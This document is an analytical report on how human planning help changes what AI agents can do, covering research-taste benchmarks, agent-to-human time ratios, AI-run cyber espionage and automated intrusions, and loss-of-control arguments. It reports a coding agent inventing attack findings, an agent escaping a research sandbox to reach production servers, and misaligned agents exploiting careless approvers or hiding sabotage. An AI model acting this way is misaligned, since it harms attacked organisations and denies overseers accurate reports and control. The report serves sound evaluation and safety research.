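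*TASTE* measures whether a model can recognise a better proposal, but a planner also has to come up with one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested this by giving six models the research literature up to 2025 and comparing their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. It covered four fields and more than 90,000 proposals. The models often picked the same tasks and general methods as human researchers, but they rarely proposed the same concrete approaches and research plans.

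A proposal can differ from later research and still be good, or even better, so experts in the study also compared AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers on presentation and were furthest behind on expected chance of success. AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had found good opportunities that people had missed.

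By this account, the models' main weakness is turning a promising direction into a workable plan, which a human planner should be able to help with. Yet in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, human ideas gave strong agents no advantage.

How easy it is to try an idea could explain the difference. An agent that can test 150 methods does not need each one to be good, because it can use the scores to choose which to keep. The proposals in *IdeaTaste* had to be good from the start. Two other benchmarks published in October also focus on research judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts, and *rTaste* (2026) looks at the early stages of research.

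Many important experiments take a long time to run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that harder alignment failures might appear only when an agent works for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. Suppose each experiment took 48 hours instead of 30 minutes. Five agents could then test only five ideas in the time they had in the study. If a person could choose those five much better than the agents, a supplied plan might make a large difference, even though it made none when experiments took 30 minutes.

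The same reasoning applies outside research. An agent looking for a flaw in its own copy of some software can fail thousands of times with little consequence. On a live network, failures can alert the defenders, so an experienced attacker's plan would help much more there. A test that lets the agent retry freely could miss most of that benefit.

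## How much human work the planning takes

If planning a job for an agent takes an expert nearly as long as doing it, the composite system adds little. Someone who spends six hours planning an eight-hour job gets through only a third more work than they would alone. If the plan takes ten minutes, as in the earlier examples, the same person can start 48 such jobs in a working day.

### The ratio of agent time to human time

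Let *A* be the time an agent works on a job and *H* the time people spend on it. The ratio of agent time to human time is:

R = A / H

If an agent works for two hours and then needs five minutes of attention, R is 24. While the person attends to one agent, 24 others can be working, so one person can keep R + 1 = 25 agents going if no two need attention at the same time.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee a large saving, since a slow agent has a high ratio too. To find the saving, call *T* the time the person would need to do the job without an agent. The person's output then rises by a factor of:

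T / H = (T / A) × R

T / A is how many times faster the agent works than the person. If the agent does the eight-hour job in two hours, T / A is 4. If the planning takes ten minutes, R is 12 and output rises 48-fold.

The table applies this to other planning times. The last column adds 20 minutes per job for checking the agent's work. All the numbers are invented, and every job is assumed to succeed.

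| Planning time per job | Agent time divided by planning time | Jobs per day, no checking | Jobs per day, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.33 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 16 | 9.6 |
| 10 minutes | 12 | 48 | 16 |
| 2 minutes | 60 | 240 | 22 |

Cutting planning time from ten minutes to two multiplies output by five if nobody checks the work, but only by about 1.4 if somebody does, because checking takes up most of the human time once plans are short. An evaluator who counts only planning time could therefore overestimate what one person can do with many agents.

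A ratio also doesn't show what the person contributed. In two minutes, a person might tell an agent "the chip is waiting for data", which it would never have worked out, or might approve a plan that the agent had already made. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the agent-alone score badly understates the first agent's abilities and is about right for the second.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

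Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives figures for agent time and human time in a real attack. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it believes was Chinese state-sponsored using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

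People chose the targets and approved the key stages, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours going from scouting a target to exploring its network from the inside, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

The ratio in that example is between 6 (60 minutes to 10) and 120 (240 minutes to 2). The low end pairs the shortest agent time with the longest human time, and the high end does the reverse. If longer jobs took longer to review, which seems more likely, the ratio was about 24 to 30. In a second example, about extracting data, the agent works for two to six hours and the human for 5 to 20 minutes. The ratio there is between 6 and 72, or about 18 to 24 if the times rise together.

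At a ratio of between 24 and 30, one operator could in principle have supervised attacks on nearly all of the targets at once. But Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10% to 20% of the effort in the whole campaign. If effort means time, the ratio was only between 4 and 9. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured effort, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. The examples could also leave out a good deal of human work, such as choosing targets and deceiving the model about the purpose of its tasks.

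The real ratio may be lower still, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Its records would not include any hours the operators spent in meetings, studying the targets or reading stolen files, or most of the time they spent building the software that ran the attacks. This kind of planning adds less time per target in a larger campaign. If building the software took 500 hours, it would add about 17 hours per target in a campaign against 30 targets, far more than the minutes in Anthropic's examples, but only ten minutes per target in a campaign against 3,000.

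#### Who did the planning

Sources differ on who broke the attacks down into tasks. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, says the human operators did. Anthropic says the group's software used Claude to divide each attack into small technical tasks, which the software then gave to other copies of Claude. The software also tracked progress and determined when to move to the next phase.

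Both descriptions could be partly right. People may have written the general order of the phases into the software once, leaving Claude to work out what each phase required for each target. Either way, the operators seem to have supplied goals and approval during the attacks more than detailed plans. This agent apparently did much of the planning, so the campaign is weaker evidence than it first appears that an agent that is bad at planning can still be dangerous with a human planner.

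It's also unclear how much the approvals contributed to success. A spy agency may want a person to authorise each escalation for political reasons, or to avoid being noticed, even if the agent would have made the same choice. There are no similar unsupervised attacks in the campaign to compare against, which we would need to measure the effect of the approvals. There is also no comparison with the same operators working without AI, so we can't tell from the campaign how much time AI saved them.

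Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This checking was part of execution rather than planning, since a better plan would not have stopped Claude from inventing results.

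Failed intrusions also increase the human time needed for each success. If five of the 30 attacks succeeded, people directed six attacks for each success, so each success took six times the human time spent per target.

### Attacks with less human direction

In an earlier case that Anthropic described in August 2025 and called "vibe hacking", people directed the AI throughout. By Anthropic's account, people intervened much less often in the later campaign, even though it was larger. So within a few months, the human role in the attacks Anthropic reported had shrunk from directing the work to approving it.

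A year later, Google described an attack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes it as part of a wider move from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system looked for weaknesses in widely used software and exploited them automatically. Until then, Google's analysts had mostly seen attackers use AI to speed up work that people still directed.

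People still had to build this system, and its configuration file contained instructions in Russian for whoever would use it. But they only had to build it once, and adding a target then takes almost no human time. The ratio of agent time to human time therefore depends almost entirely on how many targets the system attacks before someone has to update it.

The system also left many traces for investigators. That matters less to an attacker who will break into any vulnerable website than to one who wants to stay inside a particular ministry for months. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which suggests fairly broad targeting. A person may still add a lot when the attacker has one important target and needs to avoid being caught.

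The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since produced much clearer evidence of what agents can do alone. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security experts had reviewed the network's design, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. The institute turned off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models.

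Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. Both models received only a high-level goal and no human help, so they planned the attacks as well as executing them. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its simulated networks before.

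GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The institute thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A person's plan might have helped too, although nobody tested that. If so, the agent-alone score understated what Sol could do on this task. But the gap would have lasted only a few months, since newer models didn't need a plan.

The test has two limitations that bear on the value of a human planner. The institute gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, so they did not have to break in from outside, and nobody was defending the network. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that in earlier tests by the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion but struggled with a hardened network that had active defences.

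The table compares the human role in the four cases.

| Case | What people did | Human work on each target |
|---|---|---|
| "Vibe hacking", reported August 2025 | Directed the attacks | Throughout the operation |
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Chose targets, approved key stages, checked results | Minutes in each of Anthropic's two examples, plus checking |
| Automated attack, reported November 2026 | Built and set up the system | None during the intrusion |
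| AI Security Institute's tests, December 2026 | Built the network and set the goal | None during the run |

The four cases show a trend towards less human direction, but they are not a controlled comparison. The attackers had different aims, and investigators may be more likely to discover some kinds of attack than others. The institute's tests took place on an artificial network, where failure had no consequences. Still, these results make it hard to argue that hacking agents generally depend on people to plan for them. Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote in July 2026 that the most advanced systems still struggled with long-term planning and with recovering from errors. By December, at least two models could do both well enough to get through Zero Energy every time.

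### Whether the gap closes when agents stop needing a planner

Once an agent always completes a task alone, a planner can only make the work faster or cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success on Zero Energy was about $168, according to Thesis9, but its best run cost an estimated $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some of that difference may come from how soon the agent tried the right approach. If so, a few minutes of advice could save money, though lowering the cost to $50 would not make an attacker who can already afford $168 much more dangerous.

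The gap can then reappear on harder tasks. An agent that no longer needs a planner's help with an undefended network may still need it with a defended one, so a developer cannot conclude from one solved test that planners no longer make a difference on other tasks.

This distinction affects how OpenAI classifies a model. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level, if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. A model that needs a person to spend ten minutes planning for each target meets neither condition, even if that person could use it to attack 48 targets in a day. It could still fall under the lower High level, where OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol.

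A threshold of zero human work is easy to state but somewhat arbitrary from the victims' point of view. If each person could handle 48 targets a day, a gang of five could attack 240. Removing the human planner would let the gang attack still more, but most of the increase over what five people could do by hand would already have happened.

### Steering research at Google DeepMind

In research, people still seem to do more of the steering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from start to finish, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

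The 88% figure counts changes, not hours. A researcher who types one sentence of guidance and one who rewrites half the code could both count as contributing. Suppose that every change used to take the same amount of human time, and that 12% now take none. The effect on output depends on how much time the other 88% need:

| Human time on a steered change, compared with before | Changes per hour of human time, compared with before |
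|---|---|
| The same | 1.1 times as many |
| Half | 2.3 times as many |
| A tenth | 11 times as many |

So the same 88% could mean almost no saving or a very large one. Google's finding of no significant acceleration fits the top row, but it also fits the others if something besides writing code limits progress. Researchers may be waiting for chips or for the results of long experiments.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in a November interview. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are in tension but don't quite contradict each other, because AI can make a major contribution while people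 still direct most of the work. October's report is probably the better evidence on speed, since its purpose was to assess acceleration.

Data from outside the large AI companies give a different impression. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by a coding agent on the website GitHub. In 58% of them, no person intervened after the task was assigned. Of the pull requests that projects accepted without intervention, 62% contained no additional changes by the developer.

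Agents on GitHub may still need as much direction as those at Google. A developer had already done part of the planning by describing each problem and deciding to give it to the agent. The tasks may also have been easier, and some pull requests may have had no intervention because nobody wanted them.

People may also be skipping checks they should make. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied changes that affect both a program and the systems that run it. After accounting for factors such as the size of the change and the popularity of the project, the odds that a person would review a change were about 64% lower if an agent had written it. For example, if people reviewed 80% of comparable human-written changes, they would review about 59% of those written by agents. A high ratio of agent time to human time can therefore be a sign of carelessness. If a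 person directs 25 agents, that doesn't show that they can do so safely.

### Finding a plan and passing it on

Telling an agent what to do may take a minute even if working out the plan took months. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can discover new training methods. The test compared the agents' results with those of a method people had recently devised, in which an AI learns from its own previous mistakes. Working alone, the best agents achieved at most 15% of the human method's gains, though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

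An agent that received a description of the human method might do much better. If the method is already public, providing that description takes only the time needed to find the paper and write the instruction. If it isn't, the human time includes all the time the researchers spent discovering the method.

The amount of human work that planning takes affects how much a composite system adds to different risks. A criminal can often reuse methods that other attackers have developed, so a little human work may be enough. An AI company trying to move ahead of its competitors needs ideas that nobody has published. Agents can reduce the work of testing such ideas, but somebody still has to come up with them unless the agents can do that too.

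AI systems can increasingly do the planning themselves in some settings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites research in which AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than experts which ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. It also reports that staff at leading companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems. This points to less human planning, although the poor results on *TASTE* suggest that models do not yet have good research judgement in every area.

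### Human attention as the bottleneck

METR's 2024 protocol does not mainly target composite systems with a human planner, because people remain the bottleneck. But how much they limit the system depends on the ratio. Ten people can keep 250 agents going at a ratio of 24, but only 20 at a ratio of 1.

A person also needs time to remember what each agent was doing. Suppose one agent needs five minutes of guidance after every two hours of work, and another needs 40 minutes after every 16 hours. Both have a ratio of 24. If the person needs an extra five minutes each time to catch up, the ratio falls to 12 for the first agent but only to about 21 for the second. Longer stretches of independent work therefore make it easier to direct many agents, even if total guidance stays the same.

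Running many agents is easy if their work hardly matters. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly 90 agents each. Someone supervising 90 agents for eight hours a day could give each one just over five minutes a day. That may be enough for agents that post on a website, but probably not for agents doing research in which a subtle mistake could invalidate the result.

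Agents can also take over some of the supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that now delegate hours of work to other agents. If one person can direct ten lead agents, and each of those can direct ten more, the person indirectly controls 100 executors with the attention needed to direct ten. The espionage campaign had a similar structure. However, the person sees much less of what each agent does, and a mistake by one lead agent can spoil the work of the ten agents under it.

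Checking may be harder to delegate than planning. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validation as a new bottleneck in science, since agents can propose ideas faster than people can test them. A second model can check some of this work, but a person then has to decide how far to trust that model. Checking is easiest to automate when software can determine whether the AI succeeded, as in a timed programming task or an attempt to break into a network.

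Code output can rise much more than the pace of research. Anthropic reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but METR estimated that progress in the company's AI capabilities was only about twice as fast as before. The two figures cover different periods, and the extra code may be less valuable than the code engineers would have written first. Shortages of computing power could also explain some of the difference. Limited human attention is another plausible part of the explanation, because people still have to decide which work is worth doing and whether to believe the results.

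Human attention may not be a firm limit, though. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would keep progress from accelerating further. To test this, a company would have to record how its researchers spend their time, one of the measures that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes. If they spent a growing share of it choosing experiments and checking results, human attention would probably be becoming the limit.

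## Whether a human planner changes the kind of risk

A defender of current autonomy evaluations can accept that agents achieve more with a supplied plan and still argue that these evaluations can ignore composite systems with a human planner, because misuse tests should cover them. On this view, if a criminal plans an attack and an agent carries it out, the danger comes from the criminal's aims, and the criminal can call off the attack at any time.

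The usual classifications give this view some support. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the International AI Safety Report 2026 puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), makes a similar distinction based on who has bad intent. It defines misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend.

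But these definitions depend on who wants the harm, regardless of who works out the steps. A thief who tells an agent only "get me into this network" is misusing it just as much as one who dictates every command. An engineer who plans honest experiments for an agent isn't misusing it. A human planner therefore makes a composite system a misuse risk only if the planner intends harm.

### Carlsmith's planning condition

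There is still good reason to care who plans. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines how AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also have to make and execute plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people.

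Planning matters because a system that compares ways of reaching an objective may find that money, computing power or protection from being switched off would help with almost any of them. It then has a reason to seek power even if nobody asked it to. A system that only carries out the next instruction never makes this comparison. It could still do a lot of damage, but Carlsmith thinks people could contain that damage more easily because the system would not be trying to stop them. Radioactive contamination, similarly, is hard to clean up but does not resist being cleaned up.

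A model that writes a plan on request, such as a business plan, doesn't meet the condition unless it chooses its output to advance an objective. An agent that only carries out someone else's plan doesn't meet it either. This seems to favour leaving composite systems to the misuse tests.

However, Carlsmith's condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A system can qualify even if it plans only after receiving a task and has no goals afterwards. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that plans its moves in chess and other games, although it models only games and so cannot represent the value of power in the real world. Because the condition depends only on whether an agent plans, not on how much it can accomplish, an agent might plan too badly to finish a long project alone and still meet the condition while working on the part that a person gave it.

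In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that an agent can seek power in the way he worries about only if it executes its plans coherently, without abandoning them for other priorities. Good execution is therefore part of the danger. The agent also has to care about results far enough ahead to gain power and use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, hacking into extra computers would take too long to help.

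This suggests that a human planner can make an agent safer by giving it short jobs, provided the agent cares only about its current job. The planner offers less protection if the job takes a week. Carlsmith also warns that an agent could end up with longer-term aims than its designers intended, in which case short jobs might not help much.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles a user can take, from directing every stage of the work to watching it. It treats autonomy as a design choice, since a developer can make a capable agent wait for instructions or let it work alone.

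Suppose a company hires a security tester to look for weaknesses in its network, and the tester uses an agent. The table applies the five roles to this job.

| User's role | Who plans | What happens in the network test | Control the tester keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The tester | The tester decides to start with the mail server and asks the agent to scan it | The agent acts only on request or with approval |
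| Collaborator | Both | They agree on a plan, then the agent examines the website while the tester examines staff accounts | The tester can edit the agent's work or take over |
| Consultant | The agent, with advice | The agent drafts a plan and asks which systems matter most | The tester can pause the agent and request changes |
| Approver | The agent | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments, but asks before opening a customer database | The tester can refuse consequential actions |
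| Observer | The agent | The agent does the whole test and writes the report | The tester can read the log and switch the agent off |

A tester acting as an operator makes the plan, and one acting as a collaborator shares the planning with the agent. A consultant can get the plan changed, but an approver mostly permits or refuses what the agent has decided to do. People might say there is "a human in the loop" in any of the first four rows, although the human does much of the planning only as an operator or collaborator. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers chose the targets but otherwise acted mainly as approvers.

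If a thief replaced the tester, the thief could take any of the same roles and keep the same controls, but the work would be misuse. The thief's ability to stop the agent doesn't protect the company, which needs someone both able and willing to stop the attack. So the argument that a human planner can always stop the agent is reassuring only when the planner is honest.

The essay also allows the user to be another AI system, so the roles don't necessarily show whether a person is involved. If a planning model gives an agent one step at a time, the agent is at the lowest level of autonomy even if no person directs either of them. The level therefore describes the agent's relationship to its user and doesn't measure human control.

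### When an honest planner is a weak check

An honest planner can stop an agent only after noticing that something is wrong, and someone who directs many agents will mostly see summaries. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions and the planner inspects 30 of them at random. If one action is harmful, the planner has a 5% chance of seeing it, and if ten are harmful, the chance of seeing at least one is about 40%. A summary written by the agent could be worse than a random sample, since the agent might leave out what the planner needs to know.

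People can also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive form, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the system or face competitive pressure, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could lose control through disruption alone, even if AI never gained it. A person may still be writing the overall plan when this happens.

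Approvals can fail in a similar way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that disengaged users may approve actions without much thought, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get riskier actions approved. Carlsmith thinks, according to a footnote, that if a person's part in a system does not meaningfully constrain what the system does, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI system performs that part. An evaluator could apply this standard by mixing dangerous requests into those a person must approve. If the person approves nearly all the dangerous ones, the person is only slightly better as a check than a program that approves everything.

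#### Plans inside subtasks

The size of the subtasks matters too. Suppose a person divides a 160-hour project into eight 20-hour stages. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, so the best agents might complete many of these stages alone. The person's plan could be eight lines long and leave the agent to make hundreds of decisions, so it would be misleading to say that the agent only executed the plan.

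An agent can also pursue a harmless goal in a harmful way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a 2026 incident in which an agent escaped a research sandbox meant to isolate it and reached the production servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The institute saw no legitimate reason for the agent to be on the open internet.

This is a strong argument against treating a human plan as proof of human control, but it is weaker when the subtasks are small, because an agent that receives one command at a time has little room to choose how to do the task.

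#### A model in the planner's place

If the planner is another model, there may be no human check. Carlsmith imagines a company automating its chief executive's job with several systems. One writes plans, and another predicts how much money they would make. A third predicts whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the work into tasks. Together, the systems can pursue profits within the law even if none of them does so alone. A planner and an executor could likewise meet Carlsmith's planning condition only in combination, and an evaluator who tested them separately could miss this.

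A person could fill one of these positions, for example by judging whether each plan is legal, and could be an effective check on the rest. But Carlsmith expects pressure to automate such jobs as AI systems get faster and people increasingly slow them down. At the AI company in the earlier example, people's choice of experiments would take up two-thirds of each cycle once agents were fast, so automating it would save a larger share of the time than before.

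#### Research that removes the need for a planner

The company's researchers might have good intentions, choose every experiment, and still produce a model that can do AI research without them. If AI research then became self-accelerating, which Shah and colleagues consider plausible, people might have very little time to notice and respond to new problems.

The company's researchers can still stop, so it hasn't yet lost control. The danger would come from the later system, not from the agents running today's experiments. The argument therefore supports the acceleration thresholds that developers already use more strongly than it supports treating every human-planned research project as a loss-of-control risk.

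### Aims, plans and the power to halt

Much of the disagreement comes from treating who wants the outcome, who makes the plan, and who could halt it as one question. The answers can vary independently. A thief may have an agent plan an attack, and an honest engineer may plan work that a misaligned agent uses for its own ends. Each answer requires a different assessment.

| Question | Answer | What evaluators should assess |
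|---|---|---|
| Who wants the harm? | The user | What a realistic attacker could do with the model, and whether safeguards would prevent it |
| | The model | The model's aims, and whether it could evade monitoring |
| | Nobody | The chance of mistakes, and the wider effects of the work, such as faster AI progress |
| Who makes the plan? | A person | What the agent can do with a supplied plan |
| | The agent | What the agent can do alone |
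| | Another model | What the two models can do together |
| Who could halt it? | Someone who would want to | Whether that person would notice the problem in time |
| | Only someone who wants the harm | Whether the developer could detect the user and cut off access |
| | Nobody | How much harm the system could do if it kept going |

Whether a developer can stop a harmful user depends on where the model runs. A company can close an account on its own service, but it can't cut off a thief who has copied the model's weights. Shah and colleagues therefore include protecting the weights among their defences against misuse. To guard against misalignment, they recommend treating the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and close monitoring.

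A single test of whether an agent follows instructions cannot replace these assessments. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that people can carry out a catastrophic plan through an AI system only if the system reliably does what they want. Making an executor more obedient could therefore reduce the risk that it pursues its own aims but also make it more useful to criminals. Their argument concerns hypothetical systems that surpass people at virtually all cognitive work, though they think a less severe version of the tradeoff might apply to current models.

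Not every departure from a plan is a sign of misalignment. Agents in an earlier experiment often failed to carry out steps in the order they had planned, which would make them unreliable at executing someone's harmful plan but does not suggest that they had other aims. Carlsmith reserves "misalignment" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation.

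### Between a misuse test and an autonomy test

Suppose an agent is bad at planning cyberattacks but good at carrying them out. It fails when evaluators test it alone. In a second test, for misuse, beginners ask the model for advice, and it helps them very little because neither they nor the model can come up with a sound plan. An experienced criminal with a sound plan could still use the agent to attack many targets, and neither test would have revealed that risk.

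Calling this misuse would be fair, but the label helps only if the misuse test includes skilled people who direct the agent. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything, and they recommend combining safeguards when a threat belongs to more than one area.

A similar gap appears in Californian law. SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to address catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A billion-dollar attack that a criminal planned and supervised therefore seems to fall outside this part of the definition. It is less clear whether a few minutes of approvals would count as meaningful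 supervision. The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has no such condition, so expert-level help counts even if a person makes every decision.

The EU's code of practice should be less vulnerable to this problem. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that sign the code must always assess both cyber offence and loss of control. A human-planned attack can therefore come under cyber offence without proof that the agent acted alone. Detecting the danger still depends on how the developer tests for cyber offence.

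An honest planner working with a misaligned agent creates a different gap. Suppose a researcher at an AI company plans a month-long project and gives the agent access to the code for training the company's next model. Nobody is misusing the agent, and it may have a low agent-alone score because it couldn't have planned the project. But it might need only a short plan to add a flaw to the code and hide it, since the researcher has already given it access to code where a small change could do serious harm. The relevant test is whether the agent could carry out and conceal sabotage within the work it normally receives.

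*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) partly addresses this problem by assessing a model's motives, harmful capabilities and ability to evade monitoring separately. It defines autonomy as sustained action towards a goal without human intervention, so the agent in this example might score low on autonomy. But the framework lists cyber offence as a separate capability, so evaluators might still notice an agent that could do harm but cannot plan a long project.

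## How to measure an agent that gets human help

Evaluators can study human help in two ways. They can have an expert step in when an agent gets stuck and measure how much help it needs. Or they can have people work with the agent and record how long the work takes and how good the result is.

### Counting an expert's help

Researchers started counting expert help because rare successes are hard to measure. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts at a task that takes several hours, an evaluator might have to run the task hundreds of thousands of times to estimate that rate well. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers proposed estimating such rates from partial progress. Their two main methods were milestones and expert best-of-N. Another team tested both methods that year and added its own, the Expert Completion Ratio.

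Take the ten-hour training script again, with a target of under five hours. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the agent has to get three messages right: one that finds that the chip is waiting for data, one that fixes the data loading, and one that lowers the precision. (The numbers are invented.)

**Milestones.** The evaluator splits the task into stages and starts the agent many times at each one, with the earlier stages already finished. If *pᵢ* is the success rate at stage *i*, the estimated success rate for the whole task is:

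P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the agent finds the problem in 20 runs out of 100, fixes the loading in 80 and lowers the precision safely in 75, the estimate is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 12%.

**Expert best-of-N.** At each decision, the agent proposes N possible actions, say ten. The evaluator removes duplicates and ranks the rest by how probable the model considers them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action likely to make progress. Picking action number *k* costs log₂(k(k + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the top action, 2.6 for the next and 3.6 for the one after that. The estimate of what the agent would do alone is:

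P = 2^(−total bits)

If the expert picks the third action at the first decision and the top action at the other two, the help amounts to 5.6 bits and the estimate is about 2%.

**Expert Completion Ratio.** The agent again proposes N actions, but the evaluator keeps the duplicates. The expert counts how many of the proposals would make progress, *mᵢ*, and then picks the best one so that the agent can continue. The estimate is:

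P = (m₁/N) × (m₂/N) × … × (mₙ/N)

If 2, 8 and 8 of the ten proposals would work, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. In practice, the researchers adjusted each ratio slightly so that ten working proposals out of ten did not count as certain success.

Keeping duplicate proposals matters because an agent that proposes the same bad idea eight times out of ten will probably act on it when nobody is there to stop it. Expert best-of-N discards the information about how often the agent proposes each idea.

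The main advantage of milestones is that they reduce noise. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. An evaluator with a budget of 100 full runs has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. Using the same budget to test the two stages separately gives an estimate of the completion rate with about 9.5 times less variance.

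#### How the methods did

The researchers tested the methods on ten short tasks, such as fixing a program or following clues through a set of folders. The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo for some of the easier tasks. To get the true rates, the researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish. They also ran each milestone 100 times. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | True rate, every stage in order | True rate, final answer only | Milestones | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
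|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 30% | 40% | 36% | 5% | 30% |
| Work out who gave no gift | 38% | 48% | 32% | 2% | 36% |
| Follow clues through folders | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% | 37% |
| Calculate the volume of a gas | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |

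The Expert Completion Ratio's accuracy varied by task. It estimated a success rate of 29.8% on the debugging task, where the true rate was 30%, but its estimate for the gas task was 34 percentage points too low. Across all ten tasks, when every stage had to be right, its estimates were off by an average of 8 points, compared with 4 for milestones and 43 for expert best-of-N.

The milestone method was less accurate when only the final answer counted, which is how most people would judge the work. In these cases, the true success rate fell outside the method's confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks. Agents had skipped milestones or completed the stages in a different order. On the training script, for example, an agent could lower the precision before fixing the loading. It would still reach four hours, but it would fail the milestones if they were checked in the order above.

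On the task with a true success rate of 1%, the agent passed the first stage seven times in 100, and all seven solutions were poor. When the researchers restarted the second stage from a solution that a person had written, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. That is too high as an estimate of what the agent does alone, but it suggests that the agent worked better when it could build on a person's start.

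#### Why bits do not convert to success rates

Expert best-of-N gave estimates that were almost unrelated to the true success rates. A better formula could not fix this, because each step adds at least one bit to the total, even when the expert only approves the agent's top proposal. An evaluator could therefore pad an easy task with trivial steps, such as printing "hello world" at the end, until its total matched that of a very hard task, while its success rate barely changed.

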